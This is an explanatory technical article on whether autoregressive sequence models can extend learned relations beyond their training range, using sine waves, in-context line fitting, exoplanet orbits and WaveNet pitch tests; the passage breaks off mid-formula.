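# Do autoregressive sequence models extrapolate? Generalising to new inputs and extending a learned relation to unseen conditions

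## Predicting the next point, and four ways a test can differ from training

An autoregressive model predicts each element of a sequence, such as a word, a pixel, a sample of a sound wave or a planet's position, from the elements before it. The name comes from statistics, where an autoregression fits a series to its own past values. Most large language models are autoregressive, and so are Google DeepMind's raw audio generator WaveNet and its image generator PixelCNN. *Autoregressive Models in Deep Learning*, a short online survey, describes PixelCNN as probably the first deep autoregressive network.

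These models can do well on new sequences and still go wrong when a single quantity falls outside the range covered in training, such as a voice higher than any in the recordings or a ball faster than any in the videos. The law behind the data is the same inside and outside that range. Experiments are needed to determine how far a model can apply a learned law beyond the range, and researchers have reached contradictory answers, partly because they use the same name for different tests.

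### From a whole sequence to a single next step

A model of sequences has to assign a probability to every possible sequence, which sounds hopeless for a second of sound with thousands of samples. The chain rule of probability breaks the job into small pieces:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first element, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. This holds exactly for any distribution. Approximation enters when a network of finite size estimates these factors, and often also because the network reads only a window of the most recent elements instead of the full past.

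Training works on the factors one by one. Suppose a recording has three samples, and the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the values that occurred. The probability of the whole recording is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and training adjusts the network to raise that number (in practice its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum). Training uses *one-step prediction*, in which the model always predicts the next sample from the real earlier ones. Even if it rated another value more likely at the second step, it still uses the true second sample to predict the third.

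When a model generates a sequence of its own, it has no further real samples to use as input. It predicts the next element, appends the prediction to its input, drops the oldest element from the window and predicts again. This is called *closed-loop generation*, and its difference from predicting with real samples matters even when the model is nearly right. For example, a pure tone of 300 Hz recorded at 1,800 samples a second has six samples per cycle, which at a suitable volume are 0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10. Each sample equals the previous one minus the one before that. A model that has learned this rule slightly wrong might predict 1.1 times the difference. Prediction with real samples and closed-loop generation both start from the real pair 0, 10.

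| Step | True sample | One-step prediction | Closed-loop prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −10 | −11 | −10.89 |

After three steps, the results on real input and in the closed loop differ little. On real input, the error never exceeds 1, however long the recording is. In the closed loop, the swings grow by about a tenth every two samples, so after thirty samples (a sixtieth of a second) the tone is about four times as loud as it should be.

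Feeding predictions back in this way is called both "open-loop" and "closed-loop". *Closing the Loop* (2026), on forecasting with language models, uses "open-loop" because no new observation corrects the predictions. "Closed-loop" refers to the loop from the model's output to its own input.

### Four kinds of test

A model might be trained on steady tones between 200 and 400 Hz, played on a few instruments. For a pure tone, the next sample equals *c* times the current sample, minus the previous sample, where *c* depends only on pitch. At 1,800 samples a second, *c* is about 1.53 for 200 Hz, exactly 1 for 300 Hz and about 0.35 for 400 Hz. An instrument's overtones add terms to the formula, but the next sample is still a weighted sum of earlier ones, with weights that depend only on pitch.

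A recording at 300 Hz is a *new input* if it was absent from the model's training set but made under the same conditions as the recordings in that set. An ordinary held-out test set measures performance on new inputs.

Suppose instead that the flute recordings are all below 300 Hz and the clarinet recordings are all above it. A flute at 350 Hz is then a *new combination*, because the pitch and the timbre each occurred in training but never together. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls this case "out-of-combination" and points out that it can be as hard as leaving the training range, unless we make further assumptions about how the parts interact.

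To predict a tone at 600 Hz, the model must *extend the relation*. The same formula applies as in training, and only the pitch and *c* differ. Here *c* is −1, a value it did not take for any training tone. Many rules fit the data between 200 and 400 Hz but disagree at 600 Hz, so fitting the training data does not guarantee success.

Finally, the test tone could come from a plucked string at 300 Hz. The pitch is familiar, but the sound dies away, whereas every training tone held its loudness, so the next sample follows a different formula. This is a *changed relation*, and a model that fails this test may still have learned the original rule perfectly.

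The usual label "out-of-distribution" covers all of these except the new input. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism in its own field, that the label records a difference in conditions without specifying which mechanism changed. This omission is serious because what one can reasonably expect of a model depends on which mechanism changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that low error in training implies low error elsewhere only if something connects the two settings. The unchanged formula connects them for the 600 Hz tone, but the plucked string has no such connection.

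These distinctions also affect measured performance. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recover the factors that varied across a set of images, such as size, colour and position. The process that turned factors into images stayed fixed, but the test images were either a random sample, unseen combinations of factors, values from gaps inside a factor's range, or values beyond its upper end. Of more than 2,000 models trained by 17 methods, most did much worse on the other splits than on the random one. On one dataset of simple coloured shapes, however, models handled new combinations and gaps fairly well, though their performance still dropped sharply on values beyond the range.

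When shown an object larger than any in training, the networks tended to predict a size closer to the training average, though they usually still got the other factors right. A tone model with the same bias would receive 600 Hz and continue with something nearer 400 Hz. These networks estimated factors from images and did not continue sequences, so the results don't show whether autoregressive models fail in the same way.

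### Why forecasting further ahead is not a fifth kind

Long forecasts may not need a separate case, even though a model trained on one-second clips seems to go far beyond its data when it has to continue a tone for an hour.

The 300 Hz tone repeats every six samples, so a window sliding along it takes only six different forms. All six appear within the first few milliseconds, and each resembles windows from the training clips at that pitch. A model that continues the tone correctly for an hour therefore receives the same six windows repeatedly and does not extend its rule to new inputs. "Extrapolating in time" describes when the predicted sample occurs, but time is not an input to the rule.

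Time matters when another quantity changes with it. A tone that starts at 380 Hz and rises by 10 Hz every second passes 400 Hz after two seconds, and forecasting it then becomes a test of extending the relation. The same happens if the network also receives the position in the sequence as an input, because position then has its own training range.

Work on physical systems supports this distinction. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) note in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that current methods show promise in capturing the long-term behaviour of observed systems. Generalising to unobserved domains remained an open problem, and the paper proves that general-purpose networks without suitable built-in structure will usually fail at it.

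### How a model can drive itself out of range

A model's own predictions can take it outside the range of its training data, even when the test doesn't require it. In the table above, the real tone stays at the same loudness, but the model's continuation grows louder, and after thirty samples the model's input windows are four times as loud as the original tone. If the training recordings were all about equally loud, those windows are well outside their range.

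*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the main problem with training on real prefixes, because an early mistake can put the model in a region it never saw in training, where it makes further mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. The paper's remedy was to randomly feed the model either the real previous word or its own guess at each training step, using real words less often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that trained on its own guesses from the start scored 11.2, because those guesses are useless at first. Other methods add noise to the training inputs for a similar purpose.

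*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a limit on what a model can gain from training on its own output. For world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will develop, such training reduces the error that builds up along familiar trajectories but doesn't change errors outside the training data. The proof assumes that the model's output never reaches states outside that data. This seems right for pitch, since a model training on 300 Hz tones will hardly ever drift to 600 Hz, but it is doubtful for loudness. Such training would bring the windows that have grown too loud into the training data, so the range does widen, though only in the directions in which the model already errs.

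In text, errors accumulate somewhat differently. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps; at 99.9%, it takes 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether *p* stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary of words with number values and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best model had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. The researchers then made a chosen share of the totals in the history wrong. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100.

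Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-ridden text with more errors. On that account, the model is doing what it learned in training, not failing on unfamiliar input. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

A bad closed-loop result is ambiguous, but testing the model on real prefixes resolves the ambiguity. If the model predicts badly from a real 600 Hz recording, it has failed to extend the relation. If it predicts well from the recording but drifts when fed its own predictions, small errors have accumulated.

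### The quarrel over "extrapolation"

Andrei Kolmogorov in 1941 and Norbert Wiener in 1949 used "extrapolation" in an older sense, to mean predicting the future of a stationary random process, one whose statistics do not change over time. In that sense an autoregressive model extrapolates whenever it forecasts, even for the steady tone, so the question of whether it extrapolates would be moot.

Machine learning adopted a geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the *convex hull* of the training points and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. If pitch is the only coordinate and the training points range from 200 to 400 Hz, then 300 Hz is interpolation and 600 Hz is extrapolation, as one would expect.

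But a network usually receives pitch as a window of perhaps several hundred samples rather than as a single number, and that window is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points spread uniformly in a ball of *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of the earlier ones, and so count as extrapolation, unless there are more than roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* earlier points, which is about ten trillion for a hundred dimensions.

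Real data behave similarly. The three researchers passed standard image collections through a trained network and kept some of the network's internal coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 90 to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two collections of photographs. The share depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the images, so it can be low even if the images vary in only a few underlying ways.

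They conclude that successful models extrapolate almost all the time, so whether a point is inside or outside the hull reveals almost nothing about performance. The mathematics is hard to fault, but the definition is a problem, and the paper ends by hoping for better ones. If faint noise is added to each recording, an unseen tone at 300 Hz falls outside the hull just as surely as the one at 600 Hz. Calling both cases extrapolation loses the distinction people wanted the word to make. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) keeps the hull but denies that every point outside it is out-of-distribution, which also implies that the hull alone doesn't capture this distinction.

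Another objection is that no method extrapolates. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning works only between its training points, while human thought goes beyond them. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied on Twitter that no method goes beyond them. He argued that a method that seems to handle a new kind of case has found a description under which that case resembles the old ones, and is interpolating there. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) reports the exchange and answers with the example of Halley's comet. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet with a period of about 75 years, more than twice that of any planet then known. It reappeared at the end of 1758. Pre-Newtonian astronomy fitted a separate set of circles to each planet, so it could predict little about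 a new body.

The example is less clean than it looks. Similar comets had appeared in 1531, 1607 and 1682, and anyone could have predicted the next from the intervals alone; Newton's law was used to show that the three had nearly the same orbit. Dietterich could also answer that the comet is an outlier if the bodies are sorted by orbital period, but that they all obey one curve if they are described by how the Sun's pull varies with distance. Even on that curve, the comet travels out to some 35 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, while Saturn, the outermost planet Newton knew, stays near ten. The comet looks familiar only under a still more abstract description, that doubling the distance cuts the pull to a quarter wherever one starts. If we accept these redescriptions, Dietterich is right. But then finding the description was the whole achievement, and asking whether a model can extend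 a relation means asking whether it can find a description like this one.

Mitchell and colleagues give a small example, using a test that Marcus devised. A network learns to copy five-digit binary numbers but sees only even ones, so the last digit is always 0. A plain linear network fails on odd numbers, which differ from the training data in a direction along which that data never varied. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls this situation "hyperpolation". If the digits are first converted into an ordinary number, the error almost disappears, because 7 now lies between 6 and 8. The researchers chose this conversion themselves, and they acknowledge that it avoids the original problem.

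Netanyahu and colleagues turned the idea into a method with stated conditions. The method treats a new point as a familiar point plus a familiar difference, so a value out of range becomes a new combination of familiar parts. For the tones, 600 Hz is 400 plus 200, and the lowest and highest training tones are 200 Hz apart. The method fails at 700 Hz because no two training tones are 300 Hz apart. It also requires the answer to be a sum of products, each with one factor for the point and one for the difference, as in the school formula for the sine of a sum. There must be enough training pairs to determine those factors, and the single pair of tones 200 Hz apart may not be enough even for 600 Hz.

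*Exactness at Inference* (2026) goes further and proposes that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the mechanism behind the data. This condition seems too strong. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove that for certain very smooth functions, polynomials and neural networks fitted inside a box also become accurate in a larger box, and their accuracy there improves steadily as the training data grow. Yet a fitted polynomial would not usually be called the mechanism behind the data. The stricter criterion is more convincing for tasks like arithmetic, where a nearly correct answer is still wrong. In both papers, success beyond the training range depends on some structure in the target, and data from inside the range cannot by themselves confirm that the structure is there.

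For sequence models, it is most useful to define extrapolation by range. A test requires *extending a relation* when a named quantity goes outside the range of values it took in training while the true rule stays the same. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, separating "extrapolative" tests, which go beyond the range covered in training, from "compositional" ones. Defining extrapolation by range lets us distinguish a 300 Hz test from a 600 Hz one without knowing how a model represents sound. Dietterich's point may still explain why a model succeeds. Every claim has to name its quantity, because a 600 Hz tone is out of range in pitch even if none of its samples is larger than those in the training data.

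## Sine waves and straight lines outside their training range

A sine wave follows an exact formula, so when a model fails to continue one, we can work out which rule would have succeeded. Wang, Maddix and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems*, used sine waves to investigate why neural networks had forecast COVID-19 badly. They generated 2,000 curves of 60 points, with different frequencies and phases, and split them at random into training, validation and test sets. Each model received 30 points and had to predict the next 30. For a second test, they moved the same test curves up by 1.

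| Model | Error on original curves | Error on curves moved up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.012 | 1.242 |
| Fully connected network, run autoregressively | 0.009 | 1.554 |
| Transformer | 0.016 | 1.088 |
| Neural differential equation | 0.012 | 1.214 |

The errors are root-mean-square values. A sine wave stays between −1 and 1, so an error above 1 makes a forecast useless. Accumulated small errors are unlikely to explain this, because the same 30 steps on the original curves produced errors of about 0.01. Wang and colleagues took the result as evidence that such networks generalise poorly outside the training range. But moving the curves also changes the formula that links each point to the two before it.

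### What the shift does to the formula

In the formula for a pure tone, the number *c* is 2 cos *w*, where *w* is the angle by which the wave advances at each step:

$$x(t+1)=2\cos(w)\,x(t)-x(t-1)$$

This follows from the school identity sin(θ + *w*) + sin(θ − *w*) = 2 cos *w* sin θ. Now raise the whole curve by *h*, so that *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *h*. Substituting *y* − *h* for *x* gives

$$y(t+1)=2\cos(w)\,y(t)-y(t-1)+2h(1-\cos w)$$

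The last term was always 0 in training because *h* was always 0. With *h* = 1 and *w* = 0.5 (about 12.5 points per cycle), it adds 0.245 at every step.

A model that had learned the original two-point rule perfectly would have failed this test about as badly as the networks did. On real input it would miss every shifted point by 0.245. In the closed loop it would produce a clean wave of the right frequency, but centred on 0 instead of 1. Its error over 30 steps would be 1.24, compared with 1.242 for the recurrent network. Such a close match is luck, since Wang and colleagues do not state their frequencies and these figures assume one, but other moderate frequencies give similar results.

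A model that always answered 0 would have an error of about 1.22, so the error alone can't show whether the networks had learned the rule perfectly or not at all.

A different rule survives the shift. If each step is predicted from the previous two *steps* rather than from the previous two *points*, then *h* cancels:

$$y(t+1)-y(t)=2\cos(w)\,[y(t)-y(t-1)]-[y(t-1)-y(t-2)]$$

The 300 Hz tone with samples 0, 10, 10, 0, −10, −10 has 2 cos *w* = 1. Adding 5 to every sample gives 5, 15, 15, 5, −5, −5. After 5, 15, 15, the two-point rule predicts 15 − 15 = 0, but the true value is 5. The last two steps were 10 and 0, so the difference rule predicts a step of 0 − 10 = −10 and so a next sample of 15 − 10 = 5, the correct value.

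Both rules fit every curve centred on 0 exactly, so no number of such curves could favour one over the other. This makes the shift hard to classify. Under the two-point rule the relation changes, while under the difference rule it stays the same and a model would have to extend it to new values. The height of the curve never varied in training, so this is a case of what Ord calls hyperpolation.

So the experiment proves that none of the four networks had learned a rule that ignores height, but not that they had failed to learn the law of the training curves. Doubling the size of the waves or using a frequency outside the training range would have tested more cleanly whether they had learned that law. The two-point rule still holds for the doubled waves because both of its sides double.

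Forecasters often take differences for this reason. Wang and colleagues did so in their COVID-19 study, training the networks on daily new cases rather than running totals, partly to keep the test values near the training range. Even so, for one week in July 2020, the best network's average error on infections was 4,155, compared with 818 for an epidemic model with built-in equations. For deaths, however, the best network had the smaller error in all three test weeks.

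Another of their experiments avoids the ambiguity about height. It used simulated systems, such as the voltage of a nerve cell, with a control parameter (a number that sets how the system behaves) between 1.5 and 5 in training and between 0.5 and 1.5 in the test. The researchers rescaled the data so that the values stayed in the same range. The equations also stayed the same, so the experiment tested whether the models could extend a learned relation to new parameter values. The transformer's error rose from 0.102 to 0.548 and the recurrent network's from 0.093 to 0.738. The error of a method that starts from the correct equations and fits the unknown numbers to each series separately stayed at about 0.06. The comparison is uneven because this method was given the equations, while the networks had to learn the relation from data, but it shows that the test series contained enough information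 for a good forecast. Predicting the logistic map, a simple population model, at new growth rates is the same kind of test.

### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

A straight line allows a cleaner test than a raised sine wave, because its formula stays the same all along the line. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to fit lines. *In-context learning* means working out a task from examples in the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. Each prompt listed points on a line *y* = *ax* + *b*, as *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on, and ended with a new *x*, for which the model had to predict *y*. The points had no noise, so any two determined the line, and least squares, the standard line-fitting method, would recover it wherever the points lay.

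In one experiment, researchers trained a model on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1. The slope and the intercept each lay either between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. They then tested the model on the line *y* = 1.5*x* + 1.5, gradually moving the inputs out of the training interval. Both coefficients were well inside the training ranges, so only the inputs were new. The model predicted accurately within the training interval but failed abruptly once the inputs left it.

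A control experiment tested whether the network failed because the inputs were larger than those in training. A model trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also failed sharply on inputs from −1 to 0, which are no larger in magnitude. Larger inputs are therefore not necessary for the failure, but the control introduced another difference, since the model had never received a negative input.

Naim and colleagues also varied the coefficients. In training, inputs and coefficients all lay between −1 and 1. The test kept the inputs in that range but widened the range of the coefficients. The mean squared error was 0.000009 at the training range, 0.04 at twice that range, 0.62 at three times and 27 at ten times. They call this a cliff, and the error does rise more than a thousandfold between the first two figures. But larger coefficients also produce larger answers. Relative to the mean square of the correct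 answers, the error was about 2% at twice the range, 15% at three times and 65% at ten times, which looks more like a gradual rise from the edge of the training range.

Training on a wider range mostly moved the point at which the model became inaccurate. A model trained on coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 when tested across that range and 1.61 when tested across a range twice as wide. Its error on small coefficients was 0.01, which was higher than the original model's.

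Part of the failure has a mathematical explanation. A standard transformer rescales its internal vector just before reading out an answer, which keeps the vector's length below a fixed limit. A continuous readout from such vectors has a largest possible value, so the model can't follow a sloping line indefinitely. But a model that the researchers trained without the final rescaling failed in much the same way. They also found that attention, the operation that weights the examples, concentrated on fewer of them as the new *x* moved away from the training range. Flattening the attention did not help, whether they did it only after training or during training as well.

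A result in the paper's appendix casts doubt on a purely architectural explanation. A network that averages a summary of each example, and has neither attention nor a final rescaling, reached an error of 42 at ten times the coefficient range, compared with the transformer's 27. Attention and the final rescaling may well increase the error in transformers, but a network without them can fail just as badly.

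Building the fitting method into the model did help. In a hybrid model, the transformer turned the inputs into features, and a fixed formula for ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) did the fitting. Its error at ten times the training range was 0.08. The formula guarantees that doubling every *y* in the prompt doubles the prediction, as the test requires. The hybrid was less accurate than the plain transformer inside the training range, and the researchers report its results only for larger coefficients, not for shifted inputs.

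### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Two points in a prompt determine a line, but the transformer first had to learn a procedure for finding it. Its training prompts determined the correct answers only for inputs and coefficients within their range. Many procedures give those answers but can differ outside that range. Any learner faces the same difficulty.

1. The training data cover only part of the possible inputs.
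2. Infinitely many functions fit the data there equally well, or nearly so, and differ as much as one likes elsewhere.
3. Any score that uses only data from the covered part, including the error on held-out examples, rates these functions about equally.
4. A trained model still gives one definite answer for each input elsewhere.

When several rules fit the training data, a model's predictions outside the training range depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others. This bias can come from the architecture, the training method, earlier training or the form of the inputs. The model extends a relation correctly only if its bias favours the true rule.

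Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate the second premise with sin *x* and a polynomial:

$$x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040}+\frac{x^9}{362880}$$

Between −π and π, the polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is close to 800.

For the third premise they prove a limit on any method that has to choose between two such candidates. Suppose there are *n* measurements with random noise of typical size σ, and the candidates differ by a root-mean-square distance ε inside the training range. Whichever method one uses, for at least one of the two candidates its chance of choosing correctly is at most

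$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is 0.0016. With 200 measurements and noise of 0.1, no method can guarantee even a 55% chance of picking the right curve, which is little better than tossing a coin.

With about 42,000 measurements, this limit rises to 95%, so enough data can in principle distinguish these two curves. But a polynomial with a few more terms lies closer to the sine, and distinguishing it would take far more data. Without noise, the theorem places no limit on the choice between two curves that differ at the measured points. The second premise holds even then, because one can always add a term that is zero at every measured point and large somewhere else.

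The same argument applies between the training points, where infinitely many functions fit the data and disagree, yet networks predict well there. Inside the range, a modest assumption is enough. If the true function changes smoothly, an input with training points close by on both sides can't have a very different value from theirs. Far outside the range, smoothness constrains the value very little, since the polynomial is as smooth as the sine. Stronger assumptions can justify extrapolation, as in the theorem of Adcock and colleagues about very smooth functions, but the training points alone still don't determine the answer, as the argument claims.

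A preference for simple rules does not remove the problem either, because it is itself an inductive bias, and what counts as simple depends on the available building blocks. A method that can use sines needs only one term to represent a sine, while a method limited to powers of *x* needs an infinite sum.

Data from just outside the training range are much more useful than extra data inside it. Aguilar and colleagues had a procedure choose among four descriptions of a sine: one that used sines and cosines, two polynomials and the raw input. With ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, the procedure picked the right description in 244 of 300 trials. When it scored the descriptions on a strip just beyond the training range, it picked the right one every time. Using such a strip only widens the range a little, so the same argument applies beyond it, but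 it is a practical way to discover that a bias is wrong.

### How a network's parts shape its continuation

We can describe the bias fairly exactly for a common kind of network, one built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For instance, max(0, *x* − 1) is flat up to *x* = 1 and then rises in a straight line. A network with one input and one layer of ReLUs adds up many of these bent lines. Beyond the outermost bend on either side, each unit's output is either 0 or changes at a constant rate, so the sum is a straight line.

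Suppose a small network has to fit *x*² at the points 0, 1 and 2. The function

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+2\max(0,x-1)$$

gives 0, 1 and 4, as required. Above 1 its slope is always 3, so at *x* = 10 it gives 28, although the square is 100. More units between 0 and 2 would improve the fit there, and the network would still leave the range in a straight line unless some of its bends lay further out.

Deep ReLU networks also compute functions made of finitely many flat pieces, so along any fixed direction they eventually become straight, though possibly only far from the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained in the standard way, quickly approach a straight line along every direction away from the origin. Such networks therefore fail to extend most curved relations, but they can extend a linear one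 if the training data cover all directions.

The two-point rule for sine waves is a weighted sum only while the pitch stays fixed, so continuing in a straight line may help only in that case. If the pitch varies, the network also has to infer 2 cos *w* from the earlier samples, for example as [*x*(*t*) + *x*(*t*−2)] / *x*(*t*−1), and multiply the result by the current sample. The prediction is then a curved function of the input window, which a straight continuation will usually not match.

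Networks built from *tanh* units, whose S-shaped curve flattens at both ends, level off outside their training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained one on a single cycle of a sine, and over the next cycle its average error was 156% of the wave's average size. A sparse polynomial fit to the same cycle was off by more than 9,999%. TimesFM, an autoregressive forecasting model that Google had pretrained on many time series, repeated the wave and was off by 9%. When given the nearly identical polynomial instead, TimesFM again continued with a wave and was off by almost 100%. Its pretraining had made it favour repetition, which was correct only for the sine.

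### Changing the inputs, and a test on planets

A researcher can also supply the bias through the inputs. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the same tanh network sin *x* and cos *x* instead of *x*, its error on the next cycle fell from 156% to 0.3%, while its error in the training range stayed at 0.3%. The new inputs repeat every cycle, so each test point has the same input values as a point in the training range. This turns extrapolation into interpolation, as converting binary digits did in the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, because the researchers already knew the right way to represent the input. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the same inputs would have given an error of almost 100%.

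The description also has to be accurate. In a related test with two repeating inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, compared with 0.008 for the exact frequency and 0.554 without such features. Inside the range, the wrong frequency fitted slightly better than the right one.

Logarithms are a less specific choice. If *y* is a power of *x*, such as *x*², then log *y* is a straight-line function of log *x*, and linear regression can find the power without knowing it beforehand. Kepler's third law has this form. For a planet that takes *T* years to orbit a star of *M* solar masses at a distance of *a* astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), it states that

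$$T^2=\frac{a^3}{M},\qquad \log T=1.5\log a-0.5\log M$$

Aguilar and colleagues tested this on NASA's catalogue of planets around other stars. They trained on 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their star and tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU away. For a star like the Sun, orbital periods in the test range run from about 129 days to 89 years. They used linear regression, a tanh network and TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts entries in a table from example rows.

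| Method | Inputs | Error below 0.5 AU | Error from 0.5 to 20 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Raw | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| Linear regression | Logarithmic | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Neural network | Raw | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Neural network | Logarithmic | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| TabPFN | Raw | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| TabPFN | Logarithmic | 4.3% | 27.6% |

With logarithmic inputs, the three methods were almost equally accurate on the nearby planets, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which one would be accurate for more distant planets. Linear regression recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to Kepler's 1.5 and −0.5.

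The neural network improved far less, because logarithms compress the range but don't bring distant values back into the training range as sines and cosines do. A planet at 20 AU still lies beyond every training planet, so the model has to extend a straight line to reach it. Linear regression always does this, whereas a tanh network eventually levels off. A ReLU network might have done better here, so the result is stronger evidence about tanh networks than about neural networks in general.

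Converting only some of the inputs to a suitable form could produce larger errors than converting none. When linear regression was given the logarithm of the star's mass but the raw distance, its error beyond 0.5 AU exceeded 9,999%.

The test uses real planets, but many of their catalogue entries obey Kepler's law by construction, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period and use the law to calculate its distance from that period and the star's mass. This makes the test less independent of the law than it appears. Each model also received the distance and the star's mass, the only two quantities on which the period depends. None had to discover the law from motion, which one might hope a transformer that forecasts orbits step by step would do.

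## Speech at pitches the model never heard

A spoken or sung vowel resembles the steady tones in the earlier examples. The vocal folds open and close at a nearly regular rate, the *fundamental frequency* or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. The throat and mouth strengthen some overtones and weaken others, and the resulting *spectrum* distinguishes an "ah" from an "ee". At any pitch, each cycle of the wave nearly repeats the previous one, and a higher voice only has shorter cycles. A model that had learned this relation from recordings should be able to extend it to voices higher or lower than any in its training data. Speech engineers have a reason to test this because they want to change the pitch of a voice at will.

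### How WaveNet predicts a sample

van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a network to predict sound one sample at a time, with at least 16,000 samples a second. Recordings usually store each sample as one of 65,536 levels. WaveNet reduces these to 256, spaced more finely for quiet sounds, and outputs a probability for each. In closed-loop generation, it draws each new sample from these probabilities. The loudest level is fixed, so the output can't grow without limit as the slightly wrong tone rule did.

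The network consists of *causal dilated convolutions*. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in a sequence. A causal one uses only present and past values, and a dilated one skips values between those it uses. Each WaveNet layer combines the current value with the value *d* positions earlier. In the first layer *d* is 1, and it doubles with each layer up to 512, then returns to 1 and repeats.

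The *receptive field* is the stretch of past sound that can affect a prediction. Ten layers reach back 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 samples. Three such blocks reach back 3,069, and an ordinary convolution at the input brings the total to 3,070. At 22,050 samples a second, that is 0.14 seconds, or about 14 cycles of a 100 Hz voice.

WaveNet can also receive other numbers, *h*, such as a code for the speaker, a description of the sounds to pronounce, or F0. They enter every layer along with the values *x* from the layer below:

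$$z=\tanh(W_f * x+V_f * h)\odot\sigma(W_g * x+V_g * h)$$

Here *W* and *V* are learned weights and the asterisk stands for convolution. The function σ gives values between 0 and 1, so the second factor controls how much of the first passes through. The formula treats F0 like any other number and doesn't include the rule that doubling F0 halves the length of a cycle, so the network has to learn that rule from recordings.

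When WaveNet spoke new sentences in the voice it was trained on, listeners rated its US English 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best earlier system and 4.55 for real recordings.

Engineers soon used WaveNet as a *vocoder*, a program that turns acoustic features into sound. A conventional vocoder such as WORLD measures the F0, spectrum and breathiness of a recording, and WaveNet turns these features back into a wave. Changing only F0 changes the pitch. WORLD can also produce the sound itself by filtering a signal that repeats at the rate F0. The result tends to buzz, but it follows almost any F0.

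### Pure tones outside the training range

*Quasi-Periodic WaveNet* (Wu, Hayashi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether WaveNet could do the same, starting with pure tones. The network was trained on 4,000 slightly noisy tones between 80 and 400 Hz, each labelled with its F0. In the test, it received an F0 value and enough of the real tone to fill its receptive field, then generated the next second in the closed loop.

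WaveNet produced a very clean tone at 120 Hz when F0 was set to 20 Hz. The real tone supplied at the start contained almost three full cycles, so the samples and the label both indicated the right pitch. The output still had a frequency within the training range, much as the image networks of Schott and colleagues shifted large objects towards the average size.

Wu and colleagues measured pitch errors on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.06 is about a semitone and 0.69 is an octave. For tones of 10, 20, 30 and 40 Hz, WaveNet's error was 1.75. A network that always produced 120 Hz would have an error of 1.77, which suggests that WaveNet produced roughly 120 Hz for all four tones, although the paper illustrates only the 20 Hz case. All these figures come from closed-loop generation, so we can't tell from them whether WaveNet's first predictions from the real tone were already wrong.

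### Tying the network to the length of a cycle

The researchers' repair was to make the spacing in some layers depend on pitch. They multiplied *d* by

$$E=\frac{F_s}{F_0\times a}$$

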